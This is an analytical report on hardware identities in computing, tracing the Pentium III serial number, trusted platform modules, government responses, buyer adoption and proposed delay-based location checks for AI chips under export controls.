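Tags would partly fix this, because the authority could announce a new base each month and ask for one signature per chip. Six hundred chips can produce only 600 different tags, so the authority would notice the shortfall, but it couldn't follow any single chip from one month to the next. If each buyer's chips formed a separate group, it would also know whose chips were missing. The authority could therefore count chips without identifying them, provided that the issuer lets each chip join only once.

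But an investigator who finds smuggled chips needs to connect each one to its sales records to learn who sold it and which warehouse it passed through. Legal resales would also be harder, since someone would have to identify the chips to move them from one buyer's group to another's. The operator would gain very little from the anonymity, because it hardly matters which of 1,000 identical chips in one building has answered. The operator and its customers would mostly like to hide other information.

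### What a location check can keep private

An official who wants to know that a chip is not in China does not need its exact location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count it as an advantage of remote checks that they might reveal only a chip's general location. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest satellite-based checks for chips close to a country under export controls, because such cases may need unusually high accuracy. Operators there would have to give up more privacy than operators farther away.

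The workload is easier to protect, at least from a location check. The server times the chip's signed reply to a random challenge, which requires no information about what the chip is computing. The workload is at risk when the software that reports the location also reports other measurements, such as power consumption and network traffic. Someone who receives these can often tell that a customer is training a model without seeing any of its code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training from such measurements with 95 per cent accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to deceive them.

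A location check doesn't identify a cloud company's customers, because it concerns the chip and its owner. A government would learn their names through a separate rule, such as a requirement that cloud companies verify who their customers are. Cryptography can't do much to hide their identities under such a rule, because the rule's purpose is to identify them.

The remaining question is how many parties see the record. Here the old privacy certificate authority looks more useful than its successor, because one organisation could identify every chip and tell everyone else only whether a chip had passed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a scheme in which the Bureau of Industry and Security would periodically ask exporters or users to have their chips contact the nearest server at a known location. If Nvidia ran the servers and reported only the failures,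 the Bureau would not routinely learn where everyone's chips are.

The authority's ability to reveal identities later, which was considered a defect in 2004, would then make the arrangement work, because investigators could ask about a particular missing chip. But a Malaysian operator would have to trust an American company not to hand the whole record to the American government, and no signature scheme can guarantee that.

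### How much of this exists

None of these proposals comes close to offering AI chips the kind of proven anonymity that TPMs have had since about 2007. The table compares the main properties:

| Property | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A chip proves it is genuine without naming itself | Proved under standard assumptions and built into TPMs | Camenisch |
| Verifiers exclude a chip by one suspicious signature | Proved under the same assumptions and built into Intel processors | Brickell and Li |
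| An AI chip signs a timed location check under its own name | Rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| A location check reveals only a general area | Proposed | Scher and Thiergart |
| A verifier checks the workload without seeing its contents | Proposed | Scher and Thiergart; O'Gara and colleagues |
| A chip counts its own computation for a regulator | Needs research and development | Ansari |

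Researchers working on AI chips have paid more attention to identifying them than to keeping them anonymous. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) is about identifying individual chips by a fingerprint. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) likewise uses small timing differences between chips to identify them, which would let a customer check a chip without relying on Nvidia's keys. It notes that Nvidia's attestation doesn't show where a machine is, and that existing zero-knowledge proofs about network traffic don't tie the result to a particular chip in a particular place. *Penrose* (2025), which does cite work on anonymous attestation, is about collecting performance data from GPUs in ordinary use. Anonymity suits that purpose better, since a performance survey doesn't require knowing which chip sent which figure.

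Every design in the table also depends on the owner being unable to read the chip's private key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who could copy the key to a second chip could leave that chip in the permitted country to answer the challenges. TPM designers had not accounted for such attacks by the owner, but in export control the owner is the main suspect and may have help from a government's laboratories.

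Estimates differ on when the more ambitious proposals might be ready. One proposal is the "guarantee processor", a secure processor attached to an AI chip that could compare the chip's work with what the operator had declared, without leaking the contents. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering, including designs of this kind, as an idea without a working prototype. He cited an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

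## What governments did about serial numbers and trusted computing, 1999 to 2013

Governments could ban a chip or refuse to buy it, but between 1999 and 2013 they rarely did either. European officials mostly published advice, while China gave orders about its agencies' computers and wrote its own standard. In the United States, the complaint to the FTC led to no known action, and the Arizona bill seems never to have gone beyond a plan. Later accounts often overstate the legal force of these episodes, especially the one in the European Parliament.

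### The study behind the reported European ban

The Silicon Underground's *Pentium III launched Feb 28, 1999* repeats the common claim that the European Parliament considered legal measures to keep the chip out of Europeans' computers. The claim goes back to a study in *Development of Surveillance Technology and Risk of Abuse of Economic Information* (Leprévost, 1999). Franck Leprévost, of the Technical University of Berlin, wrote it for the Scientific and Technological Options Assessment panel (STOA), which advises Parliament on technology. The study had no legal force and carried a notice that it did not necessarily represent Parliament's views.

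Most of the study was about encryption. In a short section on the serial number, Leprévost argued that it was better suited to surveillance than an internet address, because internet providers normally gave users a different address each session. He cited c't for the claim that software could read the number secretly, and he did no tests of his own. He also thought it was still unclear whether people could clone the numbers, although Schneier had already explained how software could report a false one.

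He recommended that Parliament's committees do two things at the same time:

- Ask American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, what role they had played in creating the number.
- Commission independent experts to assess the risks of surveillance and forgery.

Depending on the results, the committees should then consider, "if appropriate", legal measures to keep such chips out of the computers of European citizens, firms and organisations.

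An outside expert suggested that committees might consider a ban once they had looked into the risks. The Dutch trade paper Computable, which reported on the study before its release, described the questions to the agencies and the expert assessment but didn't mention a ban. An English version of the study appeared online in November 1999, which may be why some accounts date the proposal to that month rather than April.

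Leprévost gave no evidence that the NSA or the FBI were involved with the number. But he claimed that the NSA had got Microsoft, Netscape and Lotus to weaken the email encryption they sold abroad, and anyone who believed that had reason to wonder about Intel. Parliament was worried about Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting communications, and later set up a temporary committee on it. The committee's final report was *Report on the existence of a global system* (Schmid, 2001). By then Intel had left the number out of the Pentium 4. No European law against the chip followed, and Parliament couldn't have started one alone, because proposing such laws was the European Commission's job.

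### China's notice on the Pentium III

The report that China restricted the Pentium III has better support. In July 1999 The Register's *China says no to Pentium III, chip IDs and Win98* (1999) relayed an article from Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. It quoted the Ministry of Information Industry as having found "hidden perils" in the Pentium III and in Windows 98. Cao (1999), in *The Wolf Has Come*, an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, described the ministry's notice in more detail that August:

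- Chinese PC makers had to disable the serial number.
- Government agencies and critical sectors such as banks and telecommunications had to disable it on any Pentium III computer they bought.
- Even then, they could use the computer only by itself or on an internal network.

It is fairly certain that the ministry told PC makers and agencies to switch the number off. Neither of the two official newspapers that reported the notice gives its full text, but they agree on the main points, and Intel didn't dispute them. According to Tech Monitor, Howard High said that as far as he knew, the Chinese government could still buy Pentium III computers if the number was disabled. The notice did not ban the chip, despite The Register's headline. How strictly the ministry enforced the notice is much less clear. The Register wrote that the ministry "advised" agencies, while Cao wrote that it required them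 to comply, and neither mentioned a penalty.

The third rule seems odd, because a computer can't leak its serial number while the number is turned off. Officials may have distrusted the switch, which c't had given its readers reason to doubt. Or the rule may have had little to do with the Pentium III. Cao wrote that China strictly forbade connecting any government office network to the internet, so the notice may have just repeated that policy.

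Cao mentioned users' privacy in one sentence and wrote far more about war. He worried that an enemy could disable a country by turning off its computers, and pointed out that most Chinese computers used Intel chips and Microsoft Windows. The Guangming Daily article added a commercial motive. The ministry had briefed 13 Chinese PC makers, who brought up the recent bombing of the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia and said China would be safest using its own products. China already planned to ban imports of routers and firewalls where it had alternatives.

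According to the same article, it had no alternative to Intel, so in 1999 it could only change a setting and unplug a cable. Replacing the chips took much longer. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on December 2023 guidelines for government departments to use only "safe and reliable" processors and stop using those of foreign companies.

### Europe's data protection authorities and TPM 1.2

European officials had more time to influence trusted computing, because the industry was still revising its specification when they got involved. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU countries' data protection authorities, met with the Trusted Computing Group several times in 2003. It published its conclusions in January 2004 in its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms*. The document was not binding, but companies had a reason to take it seriously because the authorities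 behind it enforced data protection law in their own countries.

The Working Party recalled that the Pentium III's number had suffered setbacks over privacy and thought researchers had learned from this. It called direct anonymous attestation an improvement. Its main reservation was that applications, not users, would select either this scheme or the older privacy certificate authority, which might collect huge amounts of data in one place. It wanted random identifiers as the first choice, with named ones used only briefly and only where a service needed them. The Working Party said nobody should call a user anonymous if a service could still build a profile of that user.

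The Working Party also rejected the claim, made by some of the group's companies, that people were entirely free to accept or refuse the system. In an office, the employer owns the PC and makes that choice. People could still refuse at home, but the Working Party doubted that this would last, because the TPM might become "a necessary feature to participate in the information society". It therefore asked for protection that didn't depend on anything the user had to do. Intel's control utility would not have met that standard even if it had worked perfectly, because it relied on the user to act.

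The Working Party said less about Schoen's main objection, that websites could refuse people who ran unapproved software. It warned that the film and music industries might use the chip against consumers, but its job was to protect personal data, and a website can refuse someone without collecting any.

The Trusted Computing Group replied two weeks later, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *TCG article 29 reply* (2004). By then, the group had created a committee on good practice. The Working Party said the group had also accepted several of its suggestions in version 1.2 of the specification.

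### Germany's demands for owner control

The German government was interested in the TPM partly as a buyer. In August 2002 its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) set up a project group of 17 people to study the chip and Palladium. The following April the government answered 26 questions from the opposition, and the Bundestag published the answers in *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (2003). Such answers inform parliament and do not bind companies, but in this one the government set a purchasing condition that federal agencies would use Palladium only if they had full control over all its security mechanisms and interfaces.

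The government saw no particular benefit for online public services, because an office needs to know which citizen it is dealing with, not which computer. Network World had made the same point about shops and the Pentium III. The government also feared that outside bodies might gain the power to decide how people could use documents, which would allow far-reaching censorship. It was less worried about foreign control, saying that American companies dominated the alliance but that it had no factual reason to expect them to gain significant control over German systems.

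In 2004 the interior and economics ministries published comments on the TPM and Palladium. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2004) called them the first fairly detailed official statement by any government. The ministries wanted a way to switch the chip off in hardware, a certification method based on zero-knowledge proofs, and a guarantee that certification authorities couldn't link a chip's keys.

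They did not ask for Schoen's owner override, though some people had proposed it in the discussions. Under their narrower idea of owner control, an owner could turn the chip off or manage its keys, but could not make it misreport the PC's software.

The government took a firmer position in the German Federal Government's *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012). The paper is dated August 2012, and the interior ministry published it on 19 November, according to FSFE (2012), a group that campaigns for free software. Secure boot, its other subject, makes a PC start only software with a signature that the PC recognises. The government accepted that these technologies could greatly improve security, but it set conditions:

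- Owners must have complete control of the security systems in their devices.
- Devices must arrive with those systems off, and owners must be able to turn them off again later without harming unrelated hardware and software.
- A manufacturer or other third party may take over control only with the owner's informed consent.

The wording is stricter for public agencies than for private users. Agencies must have sole control of their computers and may "under no circumstances" be forced to give up even part of that control to outsiders. For private users, the government "explicitly calls on" manufacturers to offer suitable devices, a request they could ignore without breaking the law.

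One condition could have directly affected what companies sold. Security-critical networks, such as those of public agencies, were to use only certified TPMs. The government thought only separate TPM chips qualified, which excluded TPM functions built into a processor.

### The Windows 8 scare of August 2013

In August 2013, about two months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about the NSA, the news site Zeit Online quoted internal papers from the German economics ministry. Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013) reported that the papers suggested trusted computing in its new form was unacceptable for federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Other outlets went further, including ITPro, which ran the headline *Windows 8 could be NSA Trojan, German government warns*. ITPro noted that the papers dated from 2012. They probably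 came from the same debate as the white paper, in which the government had already said publicly that its agencies must keep control.

The BSI responded that it was not warning the public, companies or federal agencies against Windows 8. It thought that Windows 8 with a TPM could make people safer if they could not look after their own security, but it also saw a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware. Reuters (2013) reported that the BSI added that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage. The German site 3DCenter (2013) explained that the warning mainly concerned government computers and that much of the press had mistaken it for a general one.

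The correction therefore removed the general warning but kept the narrower one. Even without an NSA backdoor, a faulty update or an attacker could change something that a ministry's PCs check when they start. If the PCs then wouldn't start and only the manufacturer could fix them, the ministry couldn't work, whatever anyone had intended.

Microsoft told Reuters that PC makers could ship their machines with the TPM off. As with the Pentium III, this left the choice to the PC maker, whereas the white paper had wanted every device to ship with the TPM off. The BSI remained interested in the technology and later commissioned a study of how Windows 10 used TPM 2.0. Firmware Security's *CERT-Bund* (2019) includes an extract from the study.

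### Germany's objection to the TPM 2.0 standard

Germany tried a more formal route in 2014, when the Trusted Computing Group submitted TPM 2.0 as an international standard. Germany asked for the draft's withdrawal in its comments of 8 October, filed on ISO/IEC's *Template for comments and secretariat observations* (2014). A national standards body can comment and vote on a draft, but it can't veto one alone.

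Its main argument was that the existing 2009 standard met the German government's requirements and the new one did not. A TPM 2.0 was on when the PC arrived, and the owner could no longer switch it off completely. The chip also divided its keys into groups called hierarchies, some of which the owner did not fully control. The PC's built-in software could delete keys from some of the groups that the owner partly controlled. Germany doubted that such a design was compatible with the right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, which its constitutional court had recognised in 2008.

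According to the comments, the group said it had made these changes mainly so that companies could manage their PCs remotely. Germany found this implausible, because those companies own their PCs and could have used an owner's controls. The objection is fair about ownership, but the changes could still have made remote management more convenient, for instance because an IT department would not have to visit each new PC to turn its chip on.

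Germany also complained that direct anonymous attestation, the privacy feature that the Working Party had welcomed ten years earlier, had become optional. Manufacturers could now leave it out, so buyers could no longer assume that every TPM supported it. The objections failed, and TPM 2.0 became an international standard in 2015.

### China's own security chip

China had more influence on TPM 2.0 because it controlled access to its market through its rules on cryptography. In October 1999, a few months after the notice on the Pentium III, its State Council issued regulations that, unlike the European papers, were law. They banned the sale of foreign encryption products and required official approval to import them. The authorities said in 2000 that the regulations covered only products whose core function was encryption. This exempted ordinary PCs and Windows, but a chip like the TPM was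 hard to exempt.

In 2007 China's cryptography authority published a specification for the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), a domestic alternative to the TPM that uses Chinese algorithms, now known as SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. TPM 1.2 depended on the RSA signature scheme and the SHA-1 hash function, so a chip that followed only that specification couldn't meet the Chinese one.

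TPM 2.0 no longer tied the chip to particular algorithms. The Trusted Computing Group put the three Chinese algorithms on its list of options, so manufacturers could follow the international specification and still use Chinese cryptography. Access to China was probably one reason for this flexibility. Another was that cryptographers had found weaknesses in SHA-1, and the group needed a way to replace algorithms without redesigning the whole chip.

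China's Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) replaced the foreign cryptography but kept a unique endorsement key in each chip, so a Chinese owner's PC can be just as identifiable as anyone else's.

### Three motives and three different remedies

Officials objected to chip identities for at least three reasons, and most of their texts combine them:

| Text | Citizens' privacy | Control of state computers | Domestic industry |
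|---|---|---|---|
| Leprévost, 1999 | Software could track users secretly | No separate demand | Forged numbers could hold back European online commerce |
| Chinese notice, as Cao and The Register describe it | Mentioned briefly | Number off, no internet connection | Chinese products are safest |
| Article 29 Working Party, 2004 | Main subject | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| German comments, 2004, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society summarises them | No linking of keys | No separate demand in the summary | No new market barriers; no licence fees for non-commercial open-source projects |
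| German Federal Government, 2012 | Privacy by design | Sole control by the agency | Fair competition for German security companies |

Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. Anonymous signatures answer much of the privacy objection, but they do not help a ministry that fears a foreign company could lock it out of its PCs, since a chip that signs anonymously can still block access to the ministry's keys. A domestic chip might satisfy that ministry and would certainly please domestic manufacturers, but it can identify citizens as easily as a foreign one.

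China's stated security concerns in 1999 were reasonable, given how much it depended on two American companies, but they were also useful to Chinese manufacturers. Buying Chinese products served both aims, so nobody can tell from the purchases alone whether security was the government's main reason.

### Which responses changed products

There is little sign that foreign governments caused Intel to drop the serial number. McCullagh wrote that Intel hoped to avoid another campaign by privacy activists, and he mentioned no government outside the United States. Leprévost's study and the Chinese notice may have added to the bad publicity. Manufacturers that obeyed the notice would have changed the settings of Pentium III PCs in China, but not the chips.

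European officials had more success with version 1.2 of the TPM. This version let the owner delegate some decisions to the user, which the Working Party called an improvement. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, it also partly met two of the German ministries' demands, for zero-knowledge certification and for creating certain keys inside the chip. Version 1.2 already had these features when the Working Party and the ministries published their papers, so the papers can't have caused them, though the meetings and hearings of 2003 might have. But the industry's cryptographers were working on anonymous attestation anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference the officials made.

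By the time of TPM 2.0, Germany had a much clearer list of demands than in 2003, but it got less. One possible explanation is that the industry no longer needed to win acceptance for the chip, as it had in 2003, when few people had one. Another is that Germany never made its conditions a requirement for selling PCs to the public. A manufacturer that ignored the German white paper risked losing some government orders at most, while one that ignored China's cryptography rules could lose legal access to the Chinese market.

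## What computer buyers accepted afterwards: evidence from adoption

Computers with built-in identities sold well after the protests of 1999 and 2002. Almost every new Windows PC now has a TPM, and Intel brought back a readable serial number in its server processors with hardly any public complaint. These sales don't show that the protesters spoke for only a small minority, because buyers often didn't know about the identity and had no alternative.

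### From a business option to a standard part

The best early evidence that anyone wanted the TPM comes from the US military, which could easily have bought PCs without one. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), issued by its chief information officer in July, required all new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers to include TPM 1.2 or later where it was available. Anyone who bought a computer without the chip when one with it was available had to justify the choice in writing. Older computers didn't need the chip.

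Most of the Department of Defense memo was about lost and stolen laptops. A year earlier, burglars had taken a government laptop and disk with the records of about 26.5 million veterans and military personnel. But the department also gave "requirements for device authentication" as a reason for buying the TPM, which means it wanted a way to identify its computers. Because it owned the computers and would check them itself, there was no conflict between the owner and an outsider.

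Buying the chip did not mean using it. The department was buying it partly for encryption products that didn't exist yet. In *New DoD encryption mandate*, posted to a cryptography mailing list that August, Ali (2007) mentioned a large company whose policy had been to ignore the TPM. He himself worried that if a motherboard failed, the encryption keys in its chip could be lost with it. This is only one anecdote about an unnamed company, but it shows why shipment figures overstate enthusiasm for the chip.

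The Trusted Computing Group claimed that hundreds of millions of PCs had TPMs by the early 2010s, and later that more than a billion devices used its technologies. The group had an interest in reporting large numbers, and the second figure includes products other than TPMs. Many of the early chips shipped switched off, and their owners may never have known about them.

The TPM then became very cheap because Intel and AMD built its functions into their processors. From July 2016, Microsoft required new PC models sold with Windows 10 to have TPM 2.0, switched on. After that, most people who bought a Windows PC got a TPM whether they wanted one or not. NSA's *CSI TPM Use Cases* (November 2024) describes the TPM as "embedded in most enterprise computing systems" and recommends it for tracking equipment, one of the uses Intel had suggested for the Pentium III's serial number.

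### Windows 11 and the end of Windows 10

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0, which gave many home users their first reason to find out whether they had a TPM. Some tried to buy one, whereas nobody is known to have paid extra for a Pentium III because it had a serial number. Shen Ye, an executive at the electronics company HTC, posted that the price of add-on TPM modules had risen from about $25 to $100 in 12 hours. Resellers caused at least some of the increase, and many of the buyers probably had a TPM in their processor that they only needed to switch on.

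Some people objected on principle. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman had founded, told people to avoid Windows 11 and repeated his argument that the TPM served Microsoft better than the computer's owner. But most complaints were about cost and waste. In December 2023 the research firm Canalys estimated that the end of Windows 10 support could turn 240 million PCs into scrap. The American consumer group PIRG estimated that up to 400 million PCs couldn't upgrade.

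PCs were often ineligible for Windows 11 because of their processor rather than their TPM. Besides requiring a TPM 2.0, Windows 11 excludes most Intel processors from before late 2017, and many of those have a working TPM 2.0. A PC from 2016 could therefore meet the TPM requirement and still be rejected.

When support ended on 14 October 2025, about two-fifths of Windows PCs were still running Windows 10, according to the web analytics firm StatCounter. In a survey that September, the British consumer group Which? estimated that 21 million people in the UK were using it. About a quarter of them planned to carry on without security updates, and one in seven planned to buy a new computer. These figures don't show how many people were rejecting the TPM, because they don't separate those who disliked the chip from those who couldn't afford a new PC or saw no reason to replace one that worked.

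Microsoft offered home users another year of updates for $30, or free if they backed up their settings through a Microsoft account. European consumer groups objected, and Microsoft dropped the backup condition in the European Economic Area, though users there still had to sign in. The account is arguably a bigger privacy problem than the TPM, since it identifies a person from one PC to the next.

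### The serial number in server processors

Intel's second serial number, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), is a 64-bit number that the manufacturer sets at the factory. Intel introduced it in 2013 in the Ivy Bridge generation of its Xeon server processors, and AMD has an equivalent in its EPYC server processors.

Tony Luck, an engineer at Intel, explained the number's purpose when he added support for it to Linux. He wrote that operators of large data centres wanted to keep track of which processors were producing errors, and that Intel could use the number to trace a processor to its factory and production run (Luck, 2016, *x86/mce*). If 40 of an operator's 50,000 processors report the same fault, the operator can use the numbers in the error log to find them, even if technicians have moved them to other servers, and Intel can check whether they came from the same batch.

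Two bits in a control register decide whether software can read the number. One enables it and the other locks it off. Intel meant them to work like this:

1. After a reset, both bits are 0, and any attempt to read the number causes an error.
2. If the administrator has opted in, the BIOS sets the enable bit.
3. A management program reads the number and stores it.
4. The program clears the enable bit and sets the lock, which makes the number unreadable until the next reset.

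The lock can't be set while the number is enabled, so software can lock the number off but never on. Luck wrote that Intel added the lock because of the "huge stink" over its earlier serial number.

The Pentium III's off switch also lasted only until the next reset, which made its serial number readable again. Gladman found this gap and Zero-Knowledge exploited it. The PPIN becomes unreadable after a reset, so a program that runs early can't read it without the privileges to enable it.

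| | Pentium III serial number | PPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Home and business PCs | Servers; some PC processors have it, normally locked off |
| Length | 96 bits, of which 64 distinguish chips of one model | 64 bits |
| After a reset | Readable | Unreadable |
| Who can read it | Any program | The operating system's kernel, or an administrator through it |
| Advertised use | Online shopping, tracking office PCs | Finding faulty processors, inventory |
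| Can it be forged? | Yes, software can report another number | Yes, for the same reason |
| Linux's default | Off | On, unless the BIOS has locked it off |
| Reaction | Boycott, complaint to the FTC | Discussion among programmers |

Lenovo Press' *Enabling Protected Processor Identification Number (PPIN) on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* explains how an administrator turns on the number. On the AMD server in its example, the administrator presses F1 during startup, sets "PPIN Opt-in" to "Enable" in the processor options and restarts. Linux 5.18 and later versions show each processor's number in a file. The guide also says that some servers do not show this option and have the number on by default, so the opt-in depends on the manufacturer, as the off switch did in 1999.

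Lenovo refers administrators to its guide to Intel On Demand for another way to read the number. Under Intel On Demand, customers pay to activate features already built into their processors, so the number again helps to tie a licence to one machine, as workstation host numbers did before 1999.

### How Linux programmers reacted

Linux switched off the Pentium III's serial number because it was "not a useful feature", according to Kirkwood (1999) in *disabling Intel PSN*. In 2001, an owner who wanted to read the number still had to use a special start-up option, according to Jones (2001) in *cpu id?*. By contrast, Luck's 2016 change made Linux turn on the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN) if it was off but not locked.

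Henrique de Moraes Holschuh, a Debian developer, objected to that default in *x86/mce* (Holschuh, 2016). He thought Linux would deserve the blame if it enabled a number that the BIOS had left off, and he wanted Linux to lock the number instead. But he praised Intel's design and expected that anyone who protested against it would "not look very reasonable". The maintainers had accepted Luck's change the day before, and Linux was still turning the number on in 2022.

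Luck wondered how much outrage there would be "this time around", since the PPIN had already been in three generations of processors. He joked that privacy activists perhaps didn't read every new edition of Intel's manual. Holschuh replied that even a careful reader would have trouble finding the number there without knowing its name. That obscurity is probably a large part of why nobody protested. By contrast, Intel had announced the Pentium III serial number at a conference and promoted it to consumers.

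Luck came back in January 2022 with a plan to show the number in a file, because it appeared only after an error and so was of little use for inventory. In *PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates* (Luck, 2022), he argued that any "paranoia" about serial numbers should have gone by then, since web companies had found a dozen other ways to track people. The maintainer Borislav Petkov deliberately argued the other side. He didn't accept that the number was harmless just because only servers had it enabled, since that could easily change. Both men agreed that only administrators should be able to read the file.

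Luck himself also thought of a privacy problem, that a company selling online services might not want customers to see that it was moving their jobs between machines. Beulich (2019), in *x86*, had already addressed this for Xen, software that divides a server into virtual machines, by proposing to block the virtual machines from reading the number. He wanted to justify the word "protected" in the number's name. Programmers at coreboot, a project that writes open-source replacements for the BIOS, went further and wrote code that locks the number off.

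The closest thing to a public reaction is *CPU serial numbers*, a 2020 discussion on the forum of Whonix, an operating system for people who want to stay anonymous. Participants worried that the number might leak into virtual machines and asked for volunteers to test this, but even in this group nobody called for a boycott. One participant thought it was more important for a computer to stop after a serious hardware error than to hide its serial number. The volunteers tested laptops, which normally have the number locked off, so their results are weak evidence about servers.

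Companies' use of the PPIN is partial evidence that they would have used the Pentium III serial number if nobody had protested. But the PPIN had different uses and different customers, and Intel had designed it to avoid the serial number's problems.

### Pluton and the computer makers

In November 2020 Microsoft announced Pluton, a security processor that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm would build into their main processors. It can do the job of a TPM, and Microsoft can update Pluton's software through Windows Update. The first PCs with it came out in 2022, but two of the largest PC makers were unenthusiastic. Lenovo shipped that year's ThinkPads with Pluton switched off, and Dell told The Register that Pluton did not fit its approach to hardware security.

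Both companies went on selling PCs with TPMs, so they weren't objecting to chips with identities. They may have been reluctant to let Microsoft maintain a part of the computer that they and their business customers had controlled until then, or they may have preferred security products they already sold. They could refuse because Windows 11 accepted an ordinary TPM. Microsoft got further in 2024 with Copilot+ PCs, a new category with its own hardware requirements, and said all of them would have Pluton on by default.

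### Games that recognise a banned PC

A cheat whose account is banned from an online game can open another one, so games companies try to recognise the PC, as the Pentium III's serial number was supposed to let shops do. For years they used disk serial numbers and network card addresses, but cheats bought programs that faked them. A TPM's endorsement key is much harder to fake, so a player banned by that key needs a different TPM, which often means a new processor or motherboard.

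Riot Games began requiring TPM 2.0 for *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* followed in late 2025, requiring both TPM 2.0 and secure boot. The companies don't publish exactly how they use the chip, but one purpose is to show that the PC started without cheating software. Schoen had listed catching cheats among the uses his owner override would have prevented.

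Here the identity clearly works against some owners, and players put up with it. Electronic Arts said it sold more than seven million copies of *Battlefield 6* in three days, though this includes console copies, and consoles are locked down anyway. Many players complained, but mostly about having to change BIOS settings or about PCs that couldn't meet the requirements. Christian Buhl, the game's technical director, said he wished the company didn't need secure boot, because it kept some people from playing. Linux users couldn't play at all, which is close to the exclusion Schoen had feared from websites. Someone who buys a used PC could also inherit the previous owner's ban.

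### Benefit, control and habituation

In most of these cases, buyers may have accepted the chip's identity features because they benefited from them. The PPIN helps data centres find faulty processors, and the TPM protects the data on a stolen laptop. Most *Battlefield* players don't cheat and want to face fewer cheaters. The Pentium III serial number gave owners very little. In an October 1999 discussion of whether Linux should let owners keep the number on, Jim (1999) saw no useful application for it except perhaps "crippleware", software that is deliberately limited. But benefit doesn't explain every case. Many home users with a TPM in 2021 had never knowingly used it, and mainly noticed that Microsoft now required it.

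Owner control explains less about what buyers accepted. In principle it could explain why they accepted the PPIN, but Lenovo's servers with the hidden option don't seem to have caused any protest either. The TPM also became more widely accepted as owners lost control of it. In its October 2014 comments on the draft TPM 2.0 standard, Germany objected that owners could no longer switch the chip off completely, and since then Windows and several popular games have begun to require a TPM. Control seems to matter most to large organisations with staff who can exercise it.

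Luck's explanation was that people are so used to being tracked that one more number doesn't bother them. But people protested against the Pentium III serial number in 1999 even though computers had other identifiers then too. That March, in *PIII/Katmai & FXSAVE support, disable serial-#, 2.2.2* (Cox, 1999), the Linux developer Alan Cox told someone worried about the Pentium III not to bother, pointing out that PCs already had unique network addresses and possibly BIOS serial numbers that nobody could turn off.

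People have kept objecting since then. In 2021 Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. A year later only about a quarter of users worldwide agreed to it, according to the analytics firm Flurry. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen. After an outcry, Microsoft made the feature optional within three weeks, then postponed it. Habituation may explain why few people worry about a processor's number when their phone reveals far more, but people still refuse tracking when they notice it and refusing is easy.

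### Buyers without an alternative

Buyers cannot easily refuse a TPM. Suppose that 30 per cent of people shopping for a Windows PC would rather not have a TPM. If they need Windows for work and every suitable PC has a TPM, they will buy one of those PCs anyway, and the sales figures will be the same as if nobody minded. They could switch to a Mac, but Apple's computers also have unique keys in their security hardware. They could run Linux on an old PC, but they would lose some of their programs and games.

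The cases therefore deserve different weight. The Department of Defense chose the TPM when it had alternatives, so its decision shows a preference, although only for computers it owned and checked itself. Dell's refusal of Pluton is good evidence for the same reason. A *Battlefield* player could have bought another game, so those sales are moderately informative. The use of Windows by a billion or so people is very weak evidence that they consented to the TPM, because most of them never got to choose it. Cloud companies that depend on Nvidia's chips have similarly little choice, although they will certainly know about the tracking.

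## Identity and location checks on AI chips: the mechanism, the mandates and the industry's response

Nvidia's recent data-centre AI chips already hold a unique private key, so the company could track them without adding a new identity. The key lets a customer check remotely that a chip is genuine. According to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, Nvidia's own documentation shows that the processors also contain the key needed for location checks (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, 2025).

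Intel's critics in 1999 could ask the company to leave out the serial number. But removing Nvidia's key would also remove a check that cloud customers use to protect their work. The disagreement is therefore about who may demand a signed response from the chip and what happens if none arrives.

### Measuring distance by delay

A signed answer shows which chip replied but not where it is. Delay-based location verification therefore also times the answer. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby.

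In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

An answer that takes 10 milliseconds through fibre comes from at most about 1,000 km away. Suppose a cloud company says it has a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal through fibre would need nearly 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is therefore not on Hainan or farther north in China. Even by radio, at almost the full speed of light, the limit would be only 1,500 km.

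This calculation ignores the time the chip needs to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the signal was travelling for only 6, and the chip is within 600 km. But subtracting the 4 milliseconds is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. Subtracting nothing is safer, though it gives a larger circle. Using several landmarks narrows the area again, because the chip must be inside every circle.

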